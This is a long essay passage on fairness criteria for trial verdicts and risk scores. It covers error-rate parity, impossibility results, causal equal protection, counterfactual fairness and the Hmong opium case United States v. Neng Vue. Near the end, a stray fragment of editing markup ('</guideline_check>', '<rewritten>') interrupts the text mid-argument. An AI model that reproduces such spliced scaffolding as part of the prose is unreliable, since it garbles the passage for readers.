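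The groups in both examples have no meaning outside them. Di Bello and colleagues therefore adapt a case about religion from Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*. A trial system treats youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes, because young people commit more of them. Muslims tend to be younger than Christians in one county and older in another. Suppose the system convicts 8% of young innocent defendants and 2% of older ones. If three quarters of innocent Muslims and one quarter of innocent Christians in the first county are young, the false conviction rates are 6.5% for Muslims and 3.5% for Christians. In the second county, the rates are reversed. Pooling the two counties, with equal numbers of defendants from each, would give a rate of 5% for both religions and show no disparity.

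Beigang points out that the same rule would count as biased against Muslims in one county and against Christians in the other, which seems absurd. This is less decisive than it seems, because a written test in English could disadvantage Poles in one town and Turks in the next, and both might have a fair complaint. The religious case is different because belonging to another religion would not have changed anyone's age, and so would not have changed the verdict, whereas growing up in a Polish family may well affect how someone writes English. The young may still have a complaint in both counties, because their age counts against them.

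### Equal rates where people are wronged

Classification parity can also hold in a trial system that is plainly unfair. Di Bello and colleagues describe such a case, using an idea from Corbett-Davies and Goel. In their example, jurors are biased against Black defendants, and so are prosecutors, who charge white people only on fairly good evidence but charge Black people on weak evidence as well.

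The original example has no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose all innocent white defendants face medium-strength evidence, and jurors convict 10% of them. Half of innocent Black defendants also face medium-strength evidence, and jurors convict 18% of them. The other half face weak evidence, and jurors convict 2%. The average of 18% and 2% is 10%, so both groups have the same false conviction rate.

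An innocent Black defendant who faces evidence of medium strength is nearly twice as likely to go to prison as an innocent white defendant who faces similar evidence. The overall false conviction rate hides this disparity because the prosecutors also brought many innocent Black people to trial on evidence too weak to persuade even a biased jury. Those people were also wronged, because they should never have been tried.

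Now suppose the prosecutors drop all the weak cases. Of 200 innocent Black defendants, jurors had been convicting 18 of the 100 who faced medium evidence and 2 of the 100 who faced weak evidence. Dropping the weak cases spares 100 innocent people a trial and prevents 2 false convictions, but it raises the false conviction rate for Black defendants from 10% to 18%, and the system fails the parity test for the first time. Conversely, a state could eliminate an embarrassing disparity by prosecuting more innocent members of the disadvantaged group on very weak evidence.

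A researcher who compared only the cases with medium evidence would have found the jurors' bias straight away. But someone who doesn't share that bias would first have to grade the strength of the evidence in each case.

### Equal error rates and equally reliable verdicts

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the risk-scoring tool COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk than white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, answered that Black and white people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both could be right because, as Hellman explains in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), ProPublica grouped people by whether they went on to reoffend, while Northpointe grouped them by score.

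The trial version of Northpointe's measure is the share of convicted defendants who are guilty, or positive predictive value (PPV). Let p be the share of defendants who are guilty, and let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of guilty defendants whom the court convicts. The false conviction rate, FPR, then follows from the definitions:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a court convicts 80% of guilty defendants, and 90% of its convictions are correct (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 90%). In a group of 900 defendants, half of them guilty, it convicts 360 of the 450 guilty defendants. A PPV of 90% means it also convicts 40 of the 450 innocent ones, a false conviction rate of 8.9%. In a second group of 900, 80% are guilty. The court convicts 576 of the 720 guilty defendants and, at the same PPV, 64 innocent ones. But this group has only 180 innocent defendants, so its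 false conviction rate is 35.6%.

The court convicts the same share of guilty defendants in both groups, and its convictions are equally likely to be correct, yet an innocent member of the second group is four times as likely to be convicted. If the court convicted only 16 of the 180 innocent defendants in the second group, the false conviction rates would match, but then 97% of its convictions in that group would be correct, against 90% in the first.

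Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that no classifier can have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal PPV across groups unless the groups have the same share of positives or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They also showed that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the groups have nearly the same share of positives or the predictions are nearly perfect.

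Some scholars conclude that fair prediction is impossible. Hedden concludes instead that some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. The example of the two rooms supports his view, because the error rates differ even though half the people in each room are positive. Differences in p are therefore only one reason error rates can differ between groups. In a trial, p is also the share of guilty people among those whom prosecutors bring to court, not a measure of how much crime a group commits. It rises or falls with how careful prosecutors are, as in the biased jury case.

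If one of the two measures has to be given up at trial, there is a good reason to give up equal PPV. Suppose jurors convict when they think guilt is at least 90% likely, or odds of 9 to 1. If they start from the share of guilty defendants in each group, the prior odds in the first group are 1 to 1, and they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. In the second group the prior odds are 4 to 1, so a ratio of 2.25 is enough. To reach the same level of certainty in both groups, jurors would convict members of the second on evidence a quarter as strong, because of what other members of the group have done. An innocent member of that group could hardly accept this as equal treatment.

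Hedden sees a similar difficulty in a variant of the coin example where the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in one room has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in the other has a 0.3 chance. A calibrated prediction then has to use room membership. Hedden would rather give up blindness to groups than calibration, which seems reasonable for coins but much less so for a verdict of guilt. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, notes that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different.

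Matching, which compares members of one group with similar members of the other, may soften the conflict. Beigang's thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), argues that modified versions of equalized odds and equal PPV can both hold if researchers use it. But causal tests bring conflicts of their own. One such test, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023), also by Beigang, argues that in some realistic circumstances any predictive algorithm that passes this test must violate both equalized odds and equal PPV.

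### Replies on behalf of the test

Several replies to Hedden start from how little his rooms resemble the settings where discrimination occurs. Anders Søgaard and colleagues object that people enter the rooms at random. Others add that the rooms are socially inert, meaning that nothing else in anyone's life depends on them. Race affects where people live, what they earn and how often the police stop them, so when error rates differ by race, it is much less likely that one group just happened to have more of the hard cases. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin alone, a risk score describes how other people with similar characteristics have behaved.

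Hedden concedes that the example is unrealistic, and that real groups with the same share of positives probably have similar spreads of risk. But Hedden argues only that fairness doesn't require equal error rates, and one counterexample, even an unrealistic one, is enough to show that. The replies don't overturn this conclusion, but they limit its use. A developer whose tool makes more mistakes about Black people can't defend it with the coin example alone.

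The philosopher David Gray Grant goes further and defends a revised version of equalized odds as a requirement of fair procedure. Grant holds that whether a person qualifies for a treatment is already settled when the decision is made, and that the relevant chances are the objective chances that the procedure will classify the person as qualified or unqualified. On this view, the relevant fact in Hedden's rooms is how strongly each coin tends to land heads. The algorithm takes this from the label, so it makes no errors in either room.

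Grant's reading suits trials well, because whether the defendant is guilty is already fixed by the time a trial begins. An innocent defendant's objective chance of being guilty is zero, so the second room could not contain innocent people whose objective chance of guilt is 0.6. That number has to be a probability based on the evidence against them. Hedden anticipates this and says that the argument works equally well with evidence-based probabilities. If people are assigned to rooms at random, the error rates of any well-calibrated algorithm may still differ between the rooms without any unfairness toward either.

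That is correct for random rooms, but it doesn't address cases where one group's innocent members face more misleading evidence than another's. Grant argues that social marginalization tends to produce such cases. For example, some accepted risk factors for reoffending in effect measure a lack of economic opportunity, so they make low-risk people from poor backgrounds look more dangerous than they are. If something similar happens at trial, it is no defense to say that the court only followed the evidence, or that one group's cases were closer to the threshold for conviction.

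Hellman defends a related measure, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If jurors demand less proof against one group, they will convict more of its innocent members and acquit fewer of its guilty ones, which raises the ratio. A group with many borderline cases may instead suffer more errors of both kinds. In the courtroom version of the rooms, the court convicts one innocent person in the first room and four in the second. It also acquits one of the ten guilty people in the first room and four of the ten in the second, so the ratio is 1 in both rooms and gives no sign of unfairness.

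The ratio isn't a foolproof test of fairness either. In Hedden's original rooms, it is 3 in one and 1 in the other, even though the algorithm used the same threshold in both. Hellman's view allows for this, because she treats a difference in ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness and denies that it is unfair in itself. The difference may be a sign of biased data, or of an algorithm that compounds an earlier injustice.

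### Treating a disparity as evidence

Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* extends this approach to statistical criteria in general. Whether violating a criterion is evidence of bias, or satisfying it is evidence of fairness, depends on how the system works and what else people know about it. Hedden's view also allows for this, so there is less disagreement about what to do with a disparity than the dispute over necessary conditions suggests.

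A disparity in error rates is strong evidence that group membership raises the risk of false conviction only if the disparity would be much less likely without such an effect. If the two groups face very different kinds of cases, we should expect unequal rates even from impartial courts, so finding them proves little. Equal rates are reassuring only if they could not result from two biases canceling each other out.

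Suppose a laboratory finds that a DNA program wrongly links 1% of innocent suspects from group A to a sample, and 2% of those from group B. When the staff sort the samples by difficulty, they find that the program makes mistakes on 0.5% of simple samples and 3% of complex ones, whichever group the suspect belongs to. The overall rates differ only because 80% of A's samples are simple, compared with 40% of B's.

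So the program treats like samples alike, and this looks like Hedden's rooms again. Whether B's innocent suspects have a complaint depends on why their samples are harder. The crimes may just have happened to leave messier traces. Or police in the neighborhoods where B's members live may swab door handles and bus seats that dozens of people have touched, after crimes for which officers elsewhere would look for a cleaner trace. In that case, an innocent member of B runs twice the risk of a false link because of how the police treat those neighborhoods. Comparing error rates would not show which explanation is correct.

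## Tracing how group membership reaches the verdict

The DNA program's error rates would be the same whether police practice or chance made group B's samples messier, so distinguishing between these explanations requires causal analysis.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, or at least its probabilities, even if every other variable in the graph stayed the same. The arrows never form a loop, because no variable can cause itself, even indirectly.

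Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain such graphs with the field's usual example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and only 35% of female applicants. Within departments, though, it accepted women about as often as men, and sometimes slightly more often. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory, draws the case with two routes:

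sex → choice of department → admission

sex → admission

Sex influences admission indirectly through the choice of department. The single arrow from sex to admission represents a direct influence, which would exist if admissions officers preferred men to women who had applied to the same department. The figures within departments suggest that this direct influence was weak or absent.

Two things can also be correlated when neither influences the other, or be correlated much more strongly than their influence on each other would explain. Suppose half of all defendants are rich, and 90% of the rich but only 10% of the poor hire a private lawyer, while the rest get a public defender. Courts acquit 40% of rich defendants with a private lawyer and 30% of those with a public defender. For poor defendants, the figures are 20% and 10%. Since nine in ten clients of private lawyers are rich, courts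 acquit 38% of these clients (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20%), but only 12% of public defenders' clients. Most of that gap is due to money, because rich defendants do better with either kind of lawyer. Wealth is a confounder here because it influences both the choice of lawyer and the verdict.

Now suppose the state gave everyone a private lawyer. Half of the clients would be rich and half poor, so courts would acquit 30%. If everyone had a public defender, they would acquit 20%. The lawyer therefore makes a difference of 10 percentage points, not 26. Pearl's notation keeps the two kinds of figure apart:

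P(acquitted | private lawyer) = 38%

P(acquitted | do(private lawyer)) = 30%

The ordinary expression describes defendants who happen to have private lawyers. The "do" expression describes an intervention that sets the variable for everybody. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow pointing into the variable, since wealth no longer affects who gets which lawyer, and leaves the other arrows in place. Researchers can calculate the result without carrying out the intervention, provided the graph is right and includes all the confounders.

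### Four connections between a group and a verdict

| Connection | Example |
|---|---|
| Correlation only | religion ← migration → age → verdict |
| Direct influence | race → verdict |
| Indirect influence | minority status → income → verdict |
| Influence through guilt | minority status → income → guilt → fingerprint → verdict |

In the example of the two counties, courts count youth as evidence of violence, and religion is connected to the verdict only by correlation. Race influences the verdict directly when jurors are more willing to convict Black defendants.

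The indirect case is harder. Suppose courts accept low income as evidence of theft, and discrimination in hiring keeps the incomes of a minority low. A defendant's minority status can then affect the verdict even if nobody in the courtroom knows it. An innocent member of the minority whom the court convicts because of a low income can truthfully say that they would probably have earned more outside the minority, and would then have been less likely to go to prison. The court may seem unbiased because it treats minority defendants exactly like other people with the same income, but that comparison hides how minority status affects the verdict through income.

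Yet in the two counties it seemed right to compare people of the same age. In the first version of their paper, Di Bello and colleagues worried that a principle that held age fixed and let income vary would be ad hoc. They used causal graphs to resolve this: the comparison should hold fixed whatever the group trait does not influence and let the rest vary with it. Age stays fixed because religion doesn't affect it, but income has to vary because minority status lowers it.

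The designers of the trial system might object that the problem lies with employers. Di Bello and colleagues concede that this is somewhat plausible and that it isn't obvious who the defendant should complain to, but they think designers shouldn't ignore the society around them. They seem right about trials, because lawmakers choose whether to admit income as evidence and can foresee who will bear the extra risk. By admitting it, lawmakers would turn a difference in income that they didn't create into a difference in innocent people's chances of going to prison.

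The same low incomes may lead more members of the minority to steal. If one of them leaves a fingerprint at the scene and the court convicts because of it, belonging to the minority has raised that person's chance of conviction, but only by making them more likely to be guilty. An innocent member of the minority left no fingerprint there and runs no extra risk by this route, so Di Bello and colleagues set the route aside. The thief may have a serious complaint about the discrimination that made them poor, and perhaps about the sentence, but not about a mistaken verdict.

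Evidence produced by the crime can still be unfair. Suppose a set of witnesses testify truthfully about what they saw, but only against Black people. Their memories are diagnostic evidence, and guilt affects the verdict through them. But race also affects the evidence by a separate route, because a white culprit would have faced no witness for the same crime. Di Bello and colleagues use the case to motivate a principle of diagnostic fairness, on which group membership may influence the verdict only through guilt.

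If these witnesses testify only when they really saw the defendant commit the crime, they don't put innocent Black defendants at risk. Suppose courts convict 80% of guilty defendants when there is a witness and 30% when there isn't. Guilty Black defendants are then convicted far more often than guilty white ones, while the risk of false conviction might be 2% for both races. Di Bello and colleagues extend their principle to both kinds of error, so the racial difference in false acquittals would breach it, but it wouldn't infringe the right of innocent defendants that Di Bello and O'Neil started from. Innocent defendants are at risk when true testimony is misleading. A witness may honestly report having seen the defendant near the shop that evening. Innocent people of both races walk past shops, but these witnesses would testify only against the Black defendants.

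### The formula

With C for conviction, A for group membership and Y for guilt, causal equal protection requires that

P(C=1 | do(Y=0), do(A=1)) = P(C=1 | do(Y=0), do(A=0))

The term do(Y=0) makes the defendant innocent by stipulation. It removes the arrows into guilt, so any effect of poverty on whether people steal is excluded from the comparison. The terms do(A=1) and do(A=0) change group membership and everything it influences except guilt. If the probability of conviction is the same either way, membership does not affect an innocent defendant's risk. The matching requirement for false acquittals sets Y to 1 and compares the probabilities that C is 0.

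The formula adds up the effects of every route from A to C that does not pass through guilt. Diagnostic fairness is stricter because it forbids each route separately. But one route may be needed to cancel another. Suppose social prejudice makes misleading evidence more common against innocent members of A, which raises their risk from 2% to 3%. If jurors learn of this and give such evidence less weight when the defendant belongs to A, the risk may fall back to 2%. Race now affects the verdict twice, once through the evidence and once through the correction, so diagnostic fairness would count the correction as a second violation. The formula gives zero, which is the right result if what matters is the risk. Di Bello and colleagues conclude that fairness may even require courts to use a protected characteristic explicitly.

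Because Di Bello and colleagues add everything up, they also don't have to judge each route. In their first version, they imagined people of a certain race who stay out of the "rat race" and earn less because of preferences that are part of their racial identity. Nobody has discriminated against these people, so the route from race to income is innocuous. They would still be at higher risk of being misclassified if an algorithm treated low income as a sign of criminality, and Di Bello and colleagues regard this as unfair too.

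The formula gives an average over the group, however, which can hide differences within it. Suppose jurors' attitudes to race raise the risk of young Black defendants by two points and lower that of old ones by two points. If there are equally many of each, the average effect is zero, although every young Black defendant has grounds for complaint. Lowering the risk of old defendants does not correct the risk of young ones. The first version dealt with this by describing the individuals being compared as specifically as possible, leaving out characteristics that the group trait influences. Comparing a young Black defendant with a young white one would then reveal the bias. It seems best to read the formula with that refinement.

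### Other causal measures

Several computer scientists had already proposed causal tests of fairness. The best known, from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), checks whether a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. The test first uses what is known about the person to estimate the background factors that the group doesn't influence. It then changes the group and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

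Their example is a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. Careful drivers of that race therefore pay extra because of their race, even though the insurer never asked about it. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the insurer's formula solves the problem, because the formula can then separate the preference for red associated with race from the preference associated with aggression. As with the jurors' correction, ignoring race can create an unfairness that using it would remove.

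Counterfactual fairness does not hold the true outcome fixed. If discrimination in employment makes some people more likely to default on a loan, then even a perfect prediction of who will default is counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues accept this because people in such a world are punished for things beyond their control. That view is defensible for loans, but in a criminal court it would mean that an infallible jury was unfair whenever discrimination had driven some people to crime. *SPARC* (2024) raises the same difficulty about medicine, where some diseases occur mostly in one sex and a good diagnosis ought to reflect that.

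Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that passes Kusner's test also gives positive predictions equally often in every group. Applied to verdicts, this would require courts to convict the same share of defendants in each group, even if the groups' rates of guilt differed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence, but causal equal protection avoids the issue by holding guilt fixed. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, in *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, described causal equal protection as counterfactual fairness conditional on the target variable, which in a trial is guilt.

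Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, ask Kusner's question only about the routes judged unfair. They don't regard it as unfair that Berkeley rejected more women because women chose more competitive departments, so they would leave that route alone and remove any direct effect of sex. If every route counts as unfair, the test becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes. Causal equal protection looks like another special case, in which every route that bypasses guilt counts as unfair. But its justification differs, because it doesn't need the moral judgment on each route that Chiappa and Gillam need before they can calculate anything. That is an advantage in a trial, where the people making those judgments would probably disagree about the routes that matter most, such as the one through income.

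Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, ask what produces an observed gap in error rates. They imagine three versions of a tool that predicts reoffending. One uses only race, another only prior convictions, and the third only other demographic information. In an artificial population where these three inputs coincide, each tool has the same gap in false positives, although the first discriminates directly, the second indirectly, and the third only through correlation. Their method splits the gap among people with the same true outcome into direct, indirect, and correlational parts.

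They also tested whether closing a gap makes the tool itself fairer. On simulated data, an unconstrained classifier had a gap in false positive rates of 48 percentage points. When they halved the gap, overall accuracy stayed at 90.4%, but the direct effect of the protected trait rose from 38 points to 62, because other influences offset it. Training the classifier to halve each part of the gap separately reduced the direct effect to 19 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Simulated data can't establish how often this happens, but the results do show that discrimination can increase even when the measured disparity falls.

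With real data from COMPAS, Zhang and Bareinboim could not calculate the direct effect for a classifier that used prior convictions, because the data didn't let them separate the relevant influences. After they dropped prior convictions and removed the direct effect, the classifier was 72.1% accurate, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained one that used every feature. They also knew who had reoffended, as far as the records showed, whereas trials provide no comparable record of who was actually guilty. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) later developed the approach into a general toolkit.

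### Innocent by stipulation and innocent in fact

The do in do(Y=0) makes a difference that is easy to miss. Suppose courts admit evidence of some trait that 40% of defendants in group A have and 10% of those in group B. Group membership influences who has the trait, and the trait makes people more likely to be guilty. Courts convict 6% of innocent defendants who have the trait and 2% of those who don't, whichever group they belong to. The two sides of the formula are then

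A: 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.6%

B: 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%

Calculating how often courts convict innocent defendants also requires knowing who is guilty. Suppose 80% of defendants with the trait and 60% of those without it are guilty. Of every 100 defendants in A, 40 have the trait, of whom 8 are innocent, and 60 lack it, of whom 24 are innocent. So only 8 of A's 32 innocent defendants, or 25%, have the trait, and the average risk across all 32 is 3.0%. In B, 2 of the 38 innocent defendants have the trait, and the average risk across all 38 is about 2.2%.

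| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Every defendant made innocent by stipulation | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Defendants who are innocent in fact | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The figures differ because looking only at innocent people excludes many of those with the trait. Stipulating that everyone is innocent keeps them all in and doesn't change who has the trait, because the trait contributes to guilt rather than resulting from it. The first approach excludes more people with the trait from group A, which had more of them to begin with, so the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to about 0.8.

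Di Bello and O'Neil defined the risk as P(convicted | innocent), an ordinary conditional probability, so by their definition an innocent member of A should complain about the smaller of these gaps. It also seems correct to leave out the guilty, since only innocent people hold the right. The 3.6% is an average that includes 68 guilty defendants in every 100, treated as though they were innocent.

On the other hand, the conditional figure depends on facts that have nothing to do with how courts treat the innocent. If 99% of defendants with the trait were guilty, instead of 80%, the rates among actual innocents would be about 2.1% and 2.0%. The disparity would almost disappear because very few innocent defendants would have the trait. But an innocent person with the trait would still face a 6% risk, and members of A would still be four times as likely to have the trait, so the causal figures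 would remain at 3.6% and 2.4%.

I think neither gap quite measures it — the complaint is about what membership did to people who are in fact innocent.

Measuring that requires asking what would have happened to A's 32 innocent defendants if they had belonged to B and stayed innocent. Suppose a quarter of those who have the trait in A would also have had it in B, and nobody else would. Then 2 of the 32 would have the trait instead of 8, and their average risk would be 2.25% instead of 3.0%. Belonging to A therefore raises their average risk by 0.75 percentage points. Zhang and Bareinboim's method isolates this effect. The rest of the observed gap, about 0.04 points, is due only to the filtering.

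Nobody can observe who would have had the trait in another group, so this figure rests on an assumption that no data could confirm. The formula needs less information, and in this model it correctly identifies whether there is a breach. But it overstates the size of the breach, which matters once lawmakers weigh the unfairness against a loss of accuracy.

### Charging decisions and the biased jury

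Comparing error rates did not reveal the jury's bias because prosecutors had also brought Black defendants to trial on weak evidence. The two biases canceled out, leaving an error rate of 10% for each race. Whether causal equal protection does better depends on how the causal graph is drawn.

Someone might draw the prosecutors' bias as an ordinary route, race → strength of the evidence → verdict. Being Black would then lower a defendant's risk through the evidence, which is weaker on average against Black defendants, and raise it through the jurors. The formula adds the routes together and gives 10% on both sides, so there is no breach.

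But the prosecutors decided which cases went to court; they didn't weaken the evidence against anybody. Race and the strength of the evidence both influence whether there is a trial, and neither influences the other. If we model charging this way, as selection, changing a defendant's race leaves the evidence unchanged. Take the 200 innocent Black defendants, half facing medium evidence and half weak evidence, of whom jurors convict 20. Suppose the same jurors would convict 10% of white defendants on medium evidence and 1% on weak evidence. They would then have convicted only 11 of the 200 if all had been white. The difference between a 10% risk of false conviction and a 5.5% risk clearly shows the bias.

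This way of drawing it is more accurate, but it doesn't follow from the formula, and a state that wanted to defend its courts could choose the other. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) shows more generally that the statistical comparison corresponding to counterfactual fairness depends on how people came to be in the data. The comparison is equalized odds when people were selected by their true outcome, and calibration when they were selected by the predictors. Prosecutors who choose cases by the strength of the evidence are selecting on a predictor, so equal error rates are a poor guide to how the jury treats people.

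### Disparities that rest on correlation

In the county where Muslims are younger, innocent Muslims may suffer more false convictions than innocent Christians for as long as the migration pattern lasts. Causal equal protection permits this as far as religion is concerned. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* (Loi, Nappo and Vigano, 2023) defends the idea behind this conclusion and proposes a counterfactual condition as necessary for discrimination. If no individual would have fared differently in another group, nobody has suffered discrimination because of their group.

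The principle of fair equality of chances, which Loi and colleagues proposed, supports the opposite conclusion, because innocent Muslims in the first county don't have the same statistical prospects as innocent Christians. The two principles conflict here, although Michele Loi is an author of both papers. The causal principle seems better at explaining who has a complaint against the court, but less good at explaining why a religious community that kept losing more innocent members to prison might reasonably want the rule changed, whatever the cause.

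The line between influence and correlation is also less firm than the county example suggests. Consider a child who grew up in a poor, segregated neighborhood, and a court that later treats this upbringing as evidence of guilt. Strictly speaking, the child's race may not have caused the family to live there. Banks and landlords reacted to the parents' race, which also influenced the child's. The graph is

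child's race ← parents' race → neighborhood → verdict

and on a literal reading the child's race is only correlated with the verdict. That can't be the right result, since it would excuse most of the effects of historical segregation. Kusner and colleagues have a remedy for cases like this. If race is a protected attribute and the mother's race is one of its causes, they say, the mother's race should be protected too. Switching race then means switching it for the family, and the neighborhood changes with it. Anyone who applies causal equal protection to housing, schooling or wealth will need some rule of this kind, and will have to decide how many generations it covers.

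### Whether race is something one can switch

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more basic objection that would apply to any of these graphs. A causal graph assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories don't work like this.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. If a causal diagram shows "Catholic" as one variable and Sunday Mass, papal infallibility and belief in the resurrection as its effects, modularity would allow all Catholics to switch from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what it means to be Catholic. This is absurd, because such practices are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than causes or effects of it. They compare holding these practices fixed to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule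 and then asking how the water behaves.

They think the same is true of sex and race. Sex as a social status partly consists of facts such as men applying more often to mathematics departments and people associating mathematics with men. If sex were only a physical feature, an admissions officer who disliked women would be like one who disliked attached earlobes. Rejecting people for their earlobes is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of discrimination that worries people about sex or race, because earlobes have no social meaning. So on this view, a causal graph wrongly treats the facts that make race morally important as separate effects of race.

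text's absence of one, so none needs justifying.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
If they are right, the question "Would the court have convicted this innocent man if he had been white?" has no clear meaning. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until one chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider. The man could have the same life and lighter skin, or he could have been born to different parents across town.

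Di Bello and colleagues only sketch an answer. They grant that changing someone's race would probably change other characteristics too, because race is embedded in complex ways in the structure of society. This is less of a problem for their principle, causal equal protection, than for most. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly criticize attempts to separate the direct effect of sex or race from the indirect ones, and causal equal protection doesn't depend on that separation because it adds all the effects together. If low income is partly what constitutes belonging to a minority, rather than an effect of it, income should still vary when membership does. The example of the people who avoid the rat race already worked this way, since their preferences were part of their racial identity.

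The formula sets group membership and guilt independently, so the two must be separable. They seem to be, since being Black, whatever it consists in, doesn't include having burgled a particular house. The formula also requires separating what is part of group membership from what is merely correlated with it, and here the objection still applies. Someone has to decide whether living in a certain neighborhood is part of race or only correlated with it, and this depends on what race is, which can't be determined from a graph.

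For some purposes one can avoid the question. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) distinguishes the protected attribute, which people often can't change, from its proxies, which they sometimes can. A researcher can't change a defendant's race but can change the name or photograph in a case file and give the two versions to different mock jurors. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments make the same mistake about race. Still, if jurors convicted more often on identical evidence when the photograph showed a Black man, lawmakers would learn something they need to know without a theory of what race is, though they would learn nothing about income or neighborhoods.

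### Who decides which groups count

A causal graph doesn't determine which of its variables deserve protection, and Kusner and colleagues take that choice as given. In 2023, Di Bello and colleagues wrote that violating the principle through a statistical profile was unfair, other things being equal, whatever the nature of the group. They later restricted the principle to socially salient groups, which excludes, for example, people who wear size 10 shoes.

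Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's earlobe example offers a reason for restricting which traits count. A trait counts when people across society treat its bearers differently, and earlobes and shoe size both clearly fail this test. But if defenders of causal equal protection include race because of its social meaning, then the more race consists of social meaning, the harder it is to say what the formula changes when it switches a person's race.

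The choice of list can matter more than the graph. If age is on the list, the courts in both counties breach the principle because youth directly influences the verdict. The argument about religion then becomes unimportant. If class is on the list, a court breaches the principle by treating low income as evidence of guilt, and nobody has to show that employers discriminate against minorities. If lawmakers left class off, showing a breach would require evidence of that discrimination, and the principle would not protect a poor defendant from the majority who ran the same extra risk.

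Another problem is that a list containing race and sex separately can miss differences between combinations of the two. Suppose the risk of false conviction is 4% for Black men and white women, and 2% for Black women and white men, with equal numbers of each. The average is 3% for each race and each sex, so the list would reveal no difference, even though innocent Black men are twice as likely to be convicted as innocent white men. The list would have to include the combination, and every added trait multiplies the number of combinations to check.

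Leaving all this to legislatures is risky, because the groups that most need to be listed may have the least influence on lawmakers. Courts could ask for evidence on whether a trait shapes how people are treated across society, since that is at least partly a factual question. But somebody has to decide how much the trait must shape their treatment for a group to be listed, which is not a factual question, and innocent people left off the list will have reason to dispute the decision.

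## Judging scores and profiles that predict who offends

Di Bello and O'Neil introduce profile evidence with a case that centered on ethnicity, which any reasonable list of protected traits would include. The case did not involve software, but a risk score invites the same inference, that a defendant is more likely to be guilty because of the kind of person they are.

In 1992, officers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, arrested Neng and Lee Vue, Hmong brothers who had emigrated from Laos and lived in Minneapolis-St. Paul. A package from Thailand, with raw opium woven into baskets, had just arrived at an apartment the brothers had rented. They said they had rented it for a third brother and two friends, also from Laos, and knew nothing about any opium. At trial, a customs supervisor estimated that 95% of the area's opium smuggling cases involved Hmong people. The jury convicted both brothers.

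In *United States of America v. Neng Vue* (1994), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the convictions because testimony about Hmong people had invited jurors to weigh ethnicity in deciding guilt. The judges held that this testimony violated the defendants' constitutional rights to due process and equal protection. They thought the evidence was sufficient to convict, but they could not rule out that the testimony had swayed the jury.

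### Two ways to read the same statistic

Di Bello and O'Neil combine the 95% with an estimate that Hmong people made up 6% of the area's population. In an area with a million residents, of whom 100 smuggle opium, 95 of the 60,000 Hmong residents would be smugglers, or 1 in 632, compared with 5 of the other 940,000 residents, or 1 in 188,000. A Hmong resident would therefore be about 297 times as likely to be a smuggler as anyone else. This ratio of the two groups' rates, called the relative risk, can be huge even when almost everyone in both groups is innocent, as 59,905 of the 60,000 Hmong residents are here.

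The likelihood ratio is the share of smugglers who are Hmong divided by the share of other people who are. Those shares are about 95% and about 6%, so the ratio is roughly 16. Di Bello and colleagues suppose that the package alone made the brothers 50% likely to be guilty, which is odds of 1 to 1. Learning that they are Hmong would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

A juror who multiplied by 297 instead would wrongly arrive at 99.7%. That number is the relative risk for a Hmong person compared with someone known not to be Hmong. It combines the 15.8-fold increase in the odds from learning that a suspect is Hmong with the roughly 18.8-fold decrease from learning that a suspect is not (15.8 × 18.8 ≈ 297). It would be the right number for choosing between two suspects, one Hmong and one not, if exactly one of them were guilty and the other evidence against them were equally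 strong.

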